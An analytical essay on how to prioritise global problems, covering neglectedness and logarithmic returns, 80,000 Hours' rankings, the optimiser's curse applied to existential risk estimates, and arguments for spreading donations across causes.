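Suppose that solving 1% of a disease would save 5,000 lives, that every 10% increase in resources solves another 1%, and that a million dollars would increase resources by 2%. The million dollars would then solve 0.2% of the disease and save 1,000 lives.

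Because the equation is true by definition, evidence can only test the numbers people put into it and whether they can estimate those numbers better than they could estimate the answer directly.

### Why other people's spending matters

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of child health. Expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

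That shows that returns diminish, but not how fast. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", which he compares to Moore's law because both are only good first approximations. It applies to fields that contain many different one-off problems. If a field has four equally valuable projects that cost $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, a sensible funder does the cheapest first. Each project then costs ten times as much as the last, so progress grows roughly with the logarithm of total spending.

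In symbols, if R is the money going to a problem and P is the share of it solved,

P = k × ln(R) + a constant,

and the progress from one more dollar is the slope of this curve,

dP/dR = k/R.

As in the model of a single problem with an unknown threshold, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there, and every doubling adds the same value, here k × ln(2). 80,000 Hours asks what doubling would do because, on a logarithmic curve, the answer doesn't depend on how crowded the field is, so people can judge tractability and neglectedness separately.

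Suppose problem A has a scale of 100 units and receives $10 billion, while problem B has a scale of 20 units and receives $0.1 billion. If doubling the resources for either problem would solve 10% of it, k is 0.1/ln(2), or about 0.144, for both.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 100 | 20 |
| Money it already receives | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Share that doubling would solve | 10% | 10% |
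| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Good done by the extra $10 million | 0.014 units | 0.275 units |

The last line is the scale multiplied by 0.144 and by the logarithm of the new total divided by the old one. For A that is 100 × 0.144 × ln(1.001), and for B it is 20 × 0.144 × ln(1.1). The money does about 19 times as much good on B, even though B is a fifth the size of A.

B's advantage is 20-fold for the first extra dollar and shrinks as its funding grows. When that funding reaches $2 billion, the next dollar does equal good on either problem, because A is five times as large and gets five times as much money. Spending is then proportional to scale, as in Ord's rule for dividing money among equally tractable risks.

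### How good is the evidence for the curve?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed logarithmic returns for science in 1978. He observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached the same law from theory before he knew of Rescher's work, then looked for more cases. One was new drug approvals in the United States, which had continued at a roughly constant pace despite exponentially growing spending. He conceded that drug companies might have had other problems besides running out of easy discoveries.

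The law can also be used to estimate tractability from a track record. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. Doubling the spending takes about 23 such increases and would therefore add around 14 months. The weak step is crediting research with the entire gain, since better food, cleaner water and higher incomes also help people live longer.

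Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the start of a field's life, when returns may be higher than it predicts, and near the end, when they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones, which suggests that returns diminish more slowly in new fields. As Cotton-Barratt says, though, counting distinguished researchers is a doubtful measure of progress.

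If A and B followed the same square-root curve, so that equal total spending solved an equal share of each, the next dollar would do only twice as much good on B as on A, instead of 20 times as much. The evidence is good for diminishing returns but moderate for this particular curve, so we can be much more confident in the direction of the adjustment for neglect than in its size.

### Deciding what counts as neglect

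A problem's low budget is a good sign only if other people have avoided the problem for bad reasons. Almost two-thirds of the world's ill health results in some way from ageing, and few institutes directly study what causes ageing. But many scientists think ageing is very hard to treat, so the small budget may partly reflect a sensible judgement. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses this example to warn that a huge and neglected problem can still be a poor choice.

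The most promising bad reason for a cause to be neglected is that other people don't value the people it would help. Suppose most donors stop funding a cause when another dollar there does no more good, by their standards, than a dollar elsewhere. Someone who cares ten times as much as they do about the people it helps will see ten times as much good in the next dollar. 80,000 Hours applies this argument to future generations. The argument works only to the extent that other donors judge the cause well. If they badly misjudged it, the point at which they stopped would be little evidence of how much good was left to do.

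Deciding which resources to count is also hard. Much of the progress on ageing comes from general biomedical research, and much of the protection against extreme pandemics comes from ordinary public health, as Shulman argued in the 2010 dispute. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people and money aimed directly at a problem, then lowers its estimate of tractability to account for the indirect work. This correction can be large. Suppose a field has $10 million of direct funding and benefits from $990 million of equally useful work in related fields. Doubling the direct funding adds only 1% to the total effort. If doubling the total would solve 10% of the problem, doubling the direct funding would solve about 0.14%. Someone who counted only the direct funding but still assumed that doubling it would solve 10% of the problem would overestimate the value of the work about 70-fold.

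The right period over which to count spending depends on the solution. Malaria nets wear out in about two years, so the relevant budget for nets covers those two years. A vaccine has to be invented only once, so the relevant figure is everything ever spent on inventing it. A problem can look neglected on this year's budget even if people have already spent decades on expensive, failed attempts to solve it.

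### If the pieces are guesses, why not guess the answer?

The simplest objection is that anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the value of an extra dollar, and could have estimated it directly. *Against neglectedness* (2017), by a forum member called Arepo, makes this objection by pointing out that the middle terms cancel, so one could just as well insert the number of dragons in Westeros as both a numerator and a denominator.

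The reply is that some quantities are easier to judge than others. A donor may have no idea how much $1,000 would improve AI safety, but have some idea of how many people work on it and what twice as many could achieve. An irrelevant quantity, such as the number of dragons, would not help with either estimate. Writing down each estimate separately also lets other people see which one they disagree with.

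This defence works best for scale and neglectedness, where there is something to measure. Tractability has to be forecast, and 80,000 Hours says it is usually the hardest of the three to score. Someone who overestimates tractability by a factor of ten will overestimate the value of the work by the same factor.

80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible where the data exist. Health economists can compare treatments by how many years of healthy life each dollar buys. Such data are hard to get for political campaigns, original research and fields where nobody has tested a remedy, and most work on existential risk falls into these categories. The three factors are therefore most useful for deciding what to look into. Once a donor has a project with a budget and a plan, an estimate of what it would achieve should count for more than the score of the problem it addresses.

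Arepo complained partly that people keep relying on neglectedness after a first look. 80,000 Hours' page on climate change had listed the US government's spending of $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem, and Arepo had met people who dismissed the whole subject because it was "not very neglected". Arepo argues that an entrepreneur would not see heavy investment in an industry as a reason to stay out of it. The comparison is imperfect, because an entrepreneur can profit by taking customers from rivals, while a donor gains nothing by paying for what somebody else would have funded. But the people Arepo describes were still mistaken. Heavy spending makes the next dollar less valuable than it would otherwise have been, but if the problem is large enough, that dollar can still do more good there than anywhere else.

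### Returns that don't diminish

If every dollar does as much good as the one before, the amount already spent on a problem doesn't affect how much good the next dollar does. Suppose each billion dollars solves 1% of problem A or 1% of problem B. An extra $10 million then solves 0.01% of either, which is worth 0.01 units on A and 0.002 on B. Money spent on A, the larger problem, therefore does five times as much good, even though B's budget is tiny.

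The equation can handle this case if people fill it in correctly. In an example from Arepo's essay, one donor gives $100 to a charity that has received $100,000, a 0.1% increase. Another gives $200 after the charity has received $1 million, an increase of only 0.02%. Arepo objects that the percentage has fallen although the gift has doubled. But if returns are constant, a 1% increase does ten times as much good when the budget is ten times as large. The second gift is a fifth of the first in percentage terms, but each percentage point is worth ten times as much, so the equation correctly gives the second gift twice the value.

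People therefore go wrong when they favour a problem because it is neglected and assume that doubling the resources spent on it would solve the same share of it as of any other problem. That assumption is safe only where returns are close to logarithmic. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, defends it as a rough rule. In his example, one cause is 300 times larger than another, but someone believes the smaller one is 100 times more tractable and so deserves a third as much money. Kwa finds the difference in size easy to believe but the difference in tractability hard to believe. To justify it, the person has to think that the small cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the large one. The last exception is important here because sceptics say it applies to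 some of the largest risks.

### Problems that are too neglected

A field may also have too little existing work for a newcomer to be useful. Someone may first have to gather data and test ideas to find out which projects are easy, and Arepo suggests that joining can become more valuable as this groundwork gets done. If a field has no organisations, a donor who wants to help may find nobody to give money to.

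80,000 Hours concedes some of this. It thinks returns may increase inside organisations and in fields where fewer than 100 people work. Its partial answer is that the first people to explore a problem learn whether it is worth others' time. If the problem turns out to be easier than anyone thought, more people can follow. This information makes early work more valuable, even when the work itself fails.

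The concession still affects much of the charity's scoring system, which gives a field 8 points for neglectedness if about 100 people work on it, 10 points if ten do and 12 if only one does. Two points represent a factor of ten, so the system treats the next worker in a field of one as 100 times as valuable as the next worker in a field of 100, other things being equal. By the charity's own account, returns might be increasing in fields this small, so the highest neglectedness scores are the least reliable. If nobody works in the field, the percentage increase is infinite and the equation breaks down. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million, unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

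Work on some problems also yields nearly all its benefit at the end. For example, a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. Arepo calls these "clustered value" problems, and argues that if finishing takes a fixed amount of work, every part of that work is equally valuable, including the last and hardest. Suppose a network of asteroid-detecting satellites costs $500 million and is useless until complete. A $50 million gift would complete the network if others had already pledged $450 million, but might achieve nothing if they had pledged nothing, so existing money makes this project more attractive to a donor.

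The usual reply is that people seldom know how much work is left, and that expected returns diminish when they don't know, as in the model of unknown difficulty behind Ord's shares. This is a good answer for fusion power or a new vaccine, but not for the satellites, because someone can quote a price for them.

### The leverage alternative

One response to these cases is to replace the third factor. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework* (2022), are mainly concerned with judging events by their long-term effects, but they also propose a different way to split the value of extra work. In place of neglectedness they use "leverage", which compares what the next unit of work achieves with what past work achieved on average. The value of extra work becomes

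scale × average progress per unit of past work × leverage.

Suppose the first $100 million spent on a problem has solved 20% of it, an average of 0.2% per million. Leverage is one half if the next million would solve 0.1%, 1 if it would solve 0.2% (constant returns), and 2 if it would solve 0.4% because the groundwork is now in place. If progress grows with the square root of spending, leverage is one half at every level of spending.

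This version allows for increasing returns, and it gives no one a reason to treat a small budget as a merit in itself. It suits problems with a record, such as vaccination, where a donor can look up the average and then ask whether the next programme will do better or worse. It helps much less with a new danger, because if past work has achieved nothing measurable, there is no average to multiply. Estimating leverage also still requires someone to judge what the next million would do, which was the original unknown. The older version at least replaces that unknown with a question about doubling, though people may forget the curve they assumed when they answered it.

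### Problems are not projects

People fund particular projects, such as a clinic or a think tank, rather than whole fields like global health or nuclear war, and projects within one field can differ more in cost-effectiveness than fields do. The 80,000 Hours career guide describes research that compared health treatments by the healthy life gained per dollar. The best treatments were about ten times as cost-effective as the average, 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. (Researchers later found errors that had exaggerated the top result, though the leading treatments still ranked highest.) In the example above, a donor who chose problem B but backed a middling project could easily do less good than one who chose A and found an outstanding project.

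Similar differences exist outside health. Arepo looked through Wikipedia's list of 76 British animal charities and counted four that seemed to focus on factory farms, where most of the suffering is. We could learn almost nothing from the total animal welfare budget about how much room there was for a fifth such charity.

Defenders can reply that nobody has time to compare every project in the world, and that the best project in a large, neglected field is likely to be better than the best project in a small, crowded one. That is a reasonable basis for deciding where to search first, but not for choosing a project. It is also a reason to score a field by its best opportunities. 80,000 Hours does something close to this when it judges tractability by looking for the most promising ways to make progress.

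Comparisons also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours notes that a well-chosen narrow problem will beat a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks better than "global health", and that a motivated person could exploit this. Dividing a problem into equal parts doesn't change the result, because each part has a smaller scale and a smaller budget. But *ITN 201*, a guide to pitfalls in these rough calculations, warns against using a broad definition of the problem for importance and a narrow one for neglectedness. If someone counts the harm from all pandemics but only the money spent on engineered ones, the work will look far more valuable than it is.

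For people choosing a career, personal fit matters as well as the problem. Arepo argues that small numbers of unusual people solve most problems, so we should evaluate pairings of a person with a cause. 80,000 Hours gives up to four points for personal fit, a factor of 100, which is more than enough to reverse the 20-fold advantage of B over A. Fit is less relevant to donors, because the effect of their money doesn't depend on their own suitability for a field.

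A commenter on Arepo's essay suggested refining this further by treating a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. An extra person would then add more to those resources when the field has plenty of money. If returns to effective resources are logarithmic, their value is half the logarithm of funding plus half the logarithm of talent, so the value of another worker depends only on how many workers there are, and the value of another dollar only on how many dollars. A rush of money into a field would then give donors, but not researchers, a reason to look elsewhere.

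### The scores of 2016

80,000 Hours scored each factor in the equation, with two points for every tenfold difference, so that one can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. For example, a risk gets 16 points for scale if solving it would cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. It gets 6 for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it, and 6 for solvability if doubling their number would solve a tenth of it, for a total of 28. Another 1,000 people would then lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or a thousandth of a percentage point each.

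EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the charity's 2016 scores for ten areas that it considered especially promising. Risks from AI came top and health in developing countries came last, with a gap of more than six points, which means the charity rated AI more than a thousand times as promising. It also offered a quiz that let readers vary the assumptions.

The size of the gap depends a lot on how much value is placed on one kind of benefit relative to another. In the scoring table that 80,000 Hours later published, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point earns as many points as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, or ending extreme poverty. The charity describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to people's values. If somebody valued the cut in extinction risk a thousand times less, AI's lead would shrink by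 six points. People who agree on all the facts about AI and malaria could therefore still rank the two problems differently.

80,000 Hours does not take its largest numbers literally either. Its scores suggested that work on some problems was 10,000 times as effective as work on others, which it said it didn't believe for two reasons. A very high score may contain a mistake, a worry related to the optimiser's curse. The future is also unpredictable, so work on an unpromising problem sometimes proves useful in ways nobody foresaw.

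The charity was reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differed by at least four points, or 100-fold, and it considered a difference of three points or less a close call. A and B differ 20-fold, or 2.6 points, so the choice between them is a close call by that standard. The standard seems about right given how uncertain real estimates are, but it means the equation can settle far fewer choices than its precise-looking answers suggest.

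### The list since then

80,000 Hours no longer gives the numbers, but it still ranks problems. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs, merged its separate lists into a single ranking, and made nuclear weapons part of the problem of war between great powers. It also removed three "meta" problems: building the effective altruism movement, improving how institutions make decisions, and global priorities research itself. The charity still valued all three, but it had found it hard to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves, which is the same difficulty about units as before.

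The new entry shows how much neglect can matter. 80,000 Hours said it was unsure how likely or how severe AI-enabled power grabs would be, but thought that extra people might still do more good there than on AI takeover because so few were working on the problem. It added that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it. This is a careful "might be the most important" claim that gives a reason to investigate.

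As of March 2026, the list began with AI systems that seek power against human interests, followed by AI-enabled power grabs and catastrophic pandemics. A group of newer issues came next, most of them about AI, such as the moral status of digital minds. After these came great-power war, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change. 80,000 Hours says work on the top problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable, in expectation, as work on a familiar cause such as education in a rich country.

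That is a much more modest claim than the 2016 one, which put AI a thousand times above health in poor countries. The career guide estimates that the best work on global health is about 100 times as effective as typical social work in a rich country. Together, the two recent figures would make work on the top problems between one and ten times as effective as the best global health work. 80,000 Hours does not draw this conclusion, and the two estimates don't compare quite the same things, but a gap of that size would be well within the margin it once used for calling a comparison close.

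The charity says its ranking depends partly on its view that AI will transform the world and may do so soon, its concern for future generations, and its willingness to back work that may well have no effect. Without these, it says, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and global health might come first for someone who also gave no moral weight to animals. But AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top for a reader who cared only about people alive today and expected transformative AI by about 2030.

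Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to it, and it warns that its views on those problems will go out of date. This weakens its ranking by marginal value, because a change in funding for a problem at the bottom of the list can make the ranking wrong as easily as a change at the top. The list is therefore better evidence about the order of AI problems than about whether extra effort still does more good on AI than on malaria.

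Critics also find it hard to see how the charity ranks problems. A forum member called Vasco asked whose judgements went into the ranking and how they were weighted. He noted that 58% of respondents to a 2022 survey of effective altruists said 80,000 Hours had been an important factor in their getting involved. Arden, the charity's website director, replied that staff and outside advisers rank the problems in surveys that the charity doesn't publish. Arden then combined their views with internal discussion and the previous list, without using a formula. The charity had dropped its numerical scores because they seemed more precise than they were, and because the calculations behind them had not really driven its views.

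Vasco proposed that the charity try a formal method of combining opinions, as forecasting groups do, or score the factors that did drive its views. Arden doubted that this should be a priority for a research staff of two, and expected new scores to mislead people in the same way. Dropping numbers that nobody relied on was honest, but it gave up one of the main advantages 80,000 Hours had claimed for the equation, that a written-out estimate lets outsiders find the step they reject. Readers who disagree can still read the charity's case for each problem, but can no longer tell how much of a problem's position comes from its size, its neglect or the judgement of whoever compiled the list.

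## The case for spreading effort instead of backing one problem

A ranking of problems can lead everyone to work on the first one, even when the people who compiled it think it is partly wrong. Some donors and researchers argue that, because the order is uncertain, problems lower on the list should get a share of the effort too.

Doubt about which problem is more important isn't enough to justify splitting money between them. Suppose a donor with $10 million thinks there is a 60% chance that each million does 10 units of good on problem X and 5 on problem Y, and a 40% chance that it is the other way round. On average, a million does 8 units of good on X and 7 on Y, so putting everything on X does 80 units and an even split does 75. Each million moved from X to Y lowers the expected total by one unit, even though there is a 40% chance that Y is the better problem.

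This is the standard reply to anyone who wants to spread effort only because the ranking is uncertain, and it is correct if the donor's assumptions hold. The donor assumed that the tenth million does as much good as the first, that the estimates need no correction, that good done on X and Y is measured in the same units, and that only the average outcome matters. Each argument for spreading effort depends on one of these assumptions being false.

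### Diminishing returns

If returns diminish, a donor with enough money will use up the best opportunities in the leading field and do more good by moving on to the next one. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) made this argument for Open Philanthropy, which was then giving to causes as different as farm animal welfare and AI risk. Karnofsky guessed that such causes could use tens of millions of dollars a year well, and that past that point, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much.

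He imagined ten options, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. If a funder gives them equal shares, the nine do 1 unit of good each and the best option does 5, for a total of 14. If the best option gets everything, it has ten times as much money but does only twice as much good, for a total of 10.

Diminishing returns justify spreading the money, but the funder can do better than an even split. If a tenfold increase in spending always doubled the good done, the leader should get ten times as much as each of the others. That gives the leader about 53% of the money and the others about 5% each, and does 15.7 units of good.

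The argument also weakens as the best option's advantage grows. On the same curve, an option 100 times as good as the others should get nearly 99% of the money. Karnofsky accepted that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He also thought that some causes, such as giving cash to poor people, could absorb a great deal of money before returns fell much.

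### The optimiser's curse

A general reason to distrust one problem's large estimated advantage is that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

*Optimizer's curse*, a reference page for effective altruists, quotes a simple illustration. An analyst estimates the value of three options, all of which are truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. That option is still worth zero, so the average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options it would be about 2.04, because more estimates give more chances for a large error.

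The analyst's errors are random, but an option is more likely to rank first if its error happened to be positive, so choosing the highest estimate also favors overestimated options. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to some of the paper's figures.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the idea to dangers to humanity. In the blogger's first example, threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing extinction, but the people studying it estimate 2%, eight times too high. Threat B has a 1% chance, and they estimate 1.1%. Their ranking puts A first, although B is four times as dangerous.

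Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed before making the estimate. In the simplest version,

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior),

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. A precise estimate has a w near 1 and hardly moves. A noisy one has a w near 0 and ends up close to the prior.

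Suppose that threats of this kind average 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that people know much more about B than about A.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2% | 1.1% |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| Weight on the estimate (w) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.8% | 0.98% |
| True probability | 0.25% | 1% |

The adjustment reverses the order because the estimate of A is much noisier. If both errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the adjusted estimates would be 1.25% for A and 0.8% for B, and A would stay in front. When every estimate is equally noisy and the prior is the same, the problem with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the one with the highest true value, but people should expect that estimate to be too high.

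It is hard to find a prior. Someone assessing a new malaria programme can look at how well hundreds of earlier health programmes worked. But a commenter on titotal's essay pointed out that nobody has a comparable record covering both health programmes and work against extinction, so it is unclear which average to adjust a surprising estimate towards.

### Are the top estimates 50,000 times too high?

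titotal's headline figure comes from a simulation in which a researcher ranks 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, so that every tenfold increase in danger makes a threat ten times rarer, and the smallest is one in ten million. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The simulation picks the threat with the highest estimate, compares the estimate with the truth, and repeats this several thousand times. In the median run, the top estimate was about 60,000 times too high. In one run the researcher would have reported a 6.64% chance of extinction from a threat whose true probability was 0.00002%.

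Commenters objected that the inputs guarantee this result. Under the power law, a threat has only a one in 100,000 chance of having a true probability of 1% or more. A list of 100 threats therefore has about a one in 1,000 chance of including at least one that dangerous, so the model all but rules out a 1% risk before anyone looks at the evidence.

titotal has a partial answer. The minimum is set so that the highest estimates look like the ones people publish. If estimates really are wrong by factors of 100, then most published figures of a few per cent must come from much smaller threats. This puts the weight on the size of the errors, which titotal inferred from the spread of answers in surveys of experts and forecasters. One commenter replied that an average of many people's estimates is less noisy than a single person's. titotal thinks that averaging helps less than it should, because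 the people who study existential risk are a close-knit group and may share the same mistakes. Another commenter called that an extraordinary claim, since researchers with quite different backgrounds have come to worry about AI, often before anyone ranked the risks.

The result also depends heavily on the inputs. If the researcher ranks ten threats instead of 100, the median overestimate falls to about 1,000. With smaller errors and a wider range of true dangers, titotal got just over 100. The essay concludes that the evidence doesn't justify a precise number.

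Another reason not to divide anyone's estimate by 50,000 is that the figure is a median, while expected value depends on the average. On titotal's own settings, a threat that the researcher puts at 1% has a median true probability of about one in 3 million. But a few threats with that estimate are far more likely, which raises the average to about one in 85,000. Someone who accepts those settings and goes by expected value should therefore divide the estimate by about 850 rather than 30,000, which is still a very large correction.

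The same distinction matters when titotal compares well-understood threats with speculative ones. In a second simulation, estimates of 50 "grounded" threats were usually within a factor of 10 of the truth, and estimates of 50 "speculative" threats were usually within a factor of 100. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was a quarter as dangerous. Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, but titotal suggests that Ord could still reasonably conclude nuclear war is the larger threat if he thinks the AI estimate is much less certain.

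When a speculative threat has an estimate of 1% and a grounded threat has an estimate 175 times lower, the speculative threat's true probability is probably the lower of the two. Its average true probability is still twice as high, at about one in 85,000 compared with about one in 170,000.

A donor who faces constant returns should still correct the estimates and then put everything on the option with the highest corrected value, so none of this shows by itself that people should spread their effort. But the correction can shrink the leader's advantage, in this case from 175-fold to twofold, and that makes diminishing returns much more important. If the leader's advantage in value per dollar shrank in the same way, a leader among ten options should get 23% of the money on Karnofsky's curve, instead of more than 99%.

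Another commenter on the essay suggested that error in the estimates could be a direct reason to spread money. If a funder predictably gives everything to the cause with the highest estimate, people who want the money have a strong reason to give high estimates, or at least not to check them too closely. Spreading money among several good options makes exaggeration less profitable. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but winner-takes-all funding plainly rewards exaggeration, and the effect would be worst where evidence is thin.

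### When there is no single measure of value

The donor in the opening example could compare X with Y because both produced units of good. Karnofsky doubted that such units always exist, and his main example was farm animals. GiveWell estimated in 2016 that $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could save about one year of human life. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages gained the equivalent of a year of hen life for every cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter morally.

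Averaging over moral views doesn't always help, because the answer can depend on the unit of value, and evidence about the interventions can't show which unit is right. Suppose a donor thinks two views are equally likely, one on which a human year is worth 100 hen years and one on which it is worth a million. A hundred dollars buys one human year through bednets or 10,000 hen years through campaigns against cages. If the donor measures value in human years, a hen year is worth about 0.005 on average, so the campaigns do about 50 times as much good as the bednets. If the donor uses hen years instead, a human year is worth about 500,000 on average, and the bednets do about 50 times as much good.

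Karnofsky's response was "worldview diversification". He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one kind of giving. He argues that a funder that finds several worldviews plausible should put substantial resources behind each. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has kept the policy. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which favour global health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. It describes moral disagreement as the most compelling reason to divide the money. Coefficient Giving generally sets the shares according to how credible each worldview seems instead of comparing results on one scale, and acknowledges that this will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

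Karnofsky also argued that people with different values would agree to something like this in advance. If an animal advocate, a malaria donor and someone worried about extinction didn't know which of them would become rich, they could agree that whoever did would give some money to the others' causes. If ten times as much money does only twice as much good, the rich person could give away nine-tenths of the money and lose only half the good it would have done for their own cause, while the other causes would gain far more than that cause lost. The argument is attractive, but it depends on returns diminishing that steeply and on deciding whose values belong in the agreement.

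Fixed budgets for each worldview can also waste money. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that giving each cause a set amount every year leads a funder to value the causes inconsistently over time. Suppose that $1,000 buys either 10 human years or 50,000 hen years this year, and either 10 human years or 10,000 hen years next year. If the funder moves $1,000 from people to hens this year and does the reverse next year, people lose nothing overall and hens gain 40,000 years. This is better regardless of how much a hen is worth compared with a person. The essay suggests that letting the worldviews trade with each other would probably fix the problem, so the objection applies to rigid shares but not to the moral case for diversification.

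### The fear of achieving nothing

A donor may accept a single measure of value and still hate the thought of spending $10 million to no effect. Suppose there are ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success regardless of its funding, and that a successful project does good in proportion to the money it received. Backing one leaves a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money equally among all ten lowers that chance to about 35% (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and the average amount of good stays the same.

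Karnofsky didn't think this mattered much in itself. Investors fear losing everything because they would go bankrupt, but nothing comparable happens to a charity whose grants fail. He did see a practical benefit in spreading grants, since a funder with ten long shots and no successes learns that something may be wrong with its judgement, while a funder with one failed long shot learns very little. It also seems odd for a donor to care whether their own money was the money that helped. If other people are already backing the other nine long shots, effort is already spread across all ten, and the donor is worrying about their own record.

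Risk aversion often changes which problem a donor chooses more than it encourages them to spread their giving. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes work at the research organisation Rethink Priorities on several kinds of risk aversion. People who most want to avoid the worst outcomes will tend to give even more to preventing extinction. People who most want to make a difference will prefer global health, where success is likely. People who dislike unknown probabilities will also prefer global health and be willing to pay for research.

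The results changed sharply with these attitudes. Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy first compared causes without risk aversion, looking only at about the next 180 years. Projects that cut extinction risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars were roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, and those that cut it by much more were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective. But once Duffy included an aversion to making no difference, or to unknown probabilities, the more speculative extinction projects quickly came out worse than doing nothing.

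The chance of backfiring explains why. In one of Duffy's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect it has is 55% likely to be good. The project therefore has an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the project is slightly worthwhile on average. If the donor counts harm one and a half times as heavily as benefit, the 9% chance of harm counts as 13.5%, which is more than the 11% chance of helping, so the project is no longer worth funding.

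Moral assumptions changed the ranking too. With Rethink Priorities' estimates of how intensely animals can feel pleasure and pain, campaigns for cage-free hens did at least as well as work to prevent extinction in every scenario Duffy considered plausible. With lower estimates for animals, work to prevent extinction came out well ahead in a few scenarios.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a cross-cause fund and a quiz called Donor Compass, which turns a donor's assumptions into a recommended split. Both use a newer model that gives each worldview a credence, a probability-like weight. *How the Donor Compass model works* starts with a donor who has $10 million, is neutral about risk, cares about people in all periods and gives animals no weight, then shows how other assumptions change the recommendation. Rethink Priorities says in *Cross-Cause Fund: our first distribution round* that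 it pools donations, divides them according to its current recommended split, and plans to refine its estimates.

The model makes it easier to see which assumption drives a recommendation, but someone still has to choose the defaults. A commenter on the launch announcement worried that half of the research team had strongly advocated for animal welfare, while nobody seemed to have a special interest in global health. The commenter had used an AI model to sort the researchers by their past work, which is weak evidence of bias, but the concern is reasonable because estimates of how much animals matter can decide the result.

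### One person, a large funder and a whole society

How widely people should spread their giving depends on how much they have to give. A donor with $1,000 can't use up the best opportunities in any field, so each dollar does about as much good as the last, and all of it should normally go to the option that seems best. Karnofsky said that worldview diversification didn't make sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. Coefficient Giving still says that smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area.

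Careers are harder to divide than money. The forum post *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (freedomandutility, 2022) argued that effective altruists had crowded into too few fields given how uncertain the rankings were. A commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, explained how this could happen even if everyone reasoned well. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is the best field, a 20% chance each for biosecurity, animal welfare and global development, and a 10% chance that it is something else. Each person can choose only one career, so they all choose AI, and nobody works on the other fields even though there is a 70% chance that one of them is the best.

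Tadepalli thought that ideally 30% of people would work on AI, 20% on biosecurity and so on. That is right in the special case where only one field turns out to matter and progress in it grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. If returns were constant, everyone should work on AI, and if several fields matter, the right shares depend on how much good each can do. In another comment, Thomas Kwa objected that a ranking's lack of hard evidence doesn't show that it is overconfident. A critic who narrows the gaps between problems in every ranking for that reason could narrow them again and again until all problems looked equally good.

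A community can still spread out while each member backs a single problem, if people notice how many others have already joined each field. This works badly when people choose at the same time or rely on old figures, and a career is much harder to reverse than a donation.

For a large funder, diminishing returns are a practical problem. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tended to fund each cause until returns fell steeply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. It also valued having staff who knew several fields, because it could then expand quickly in one of them if its views changed.

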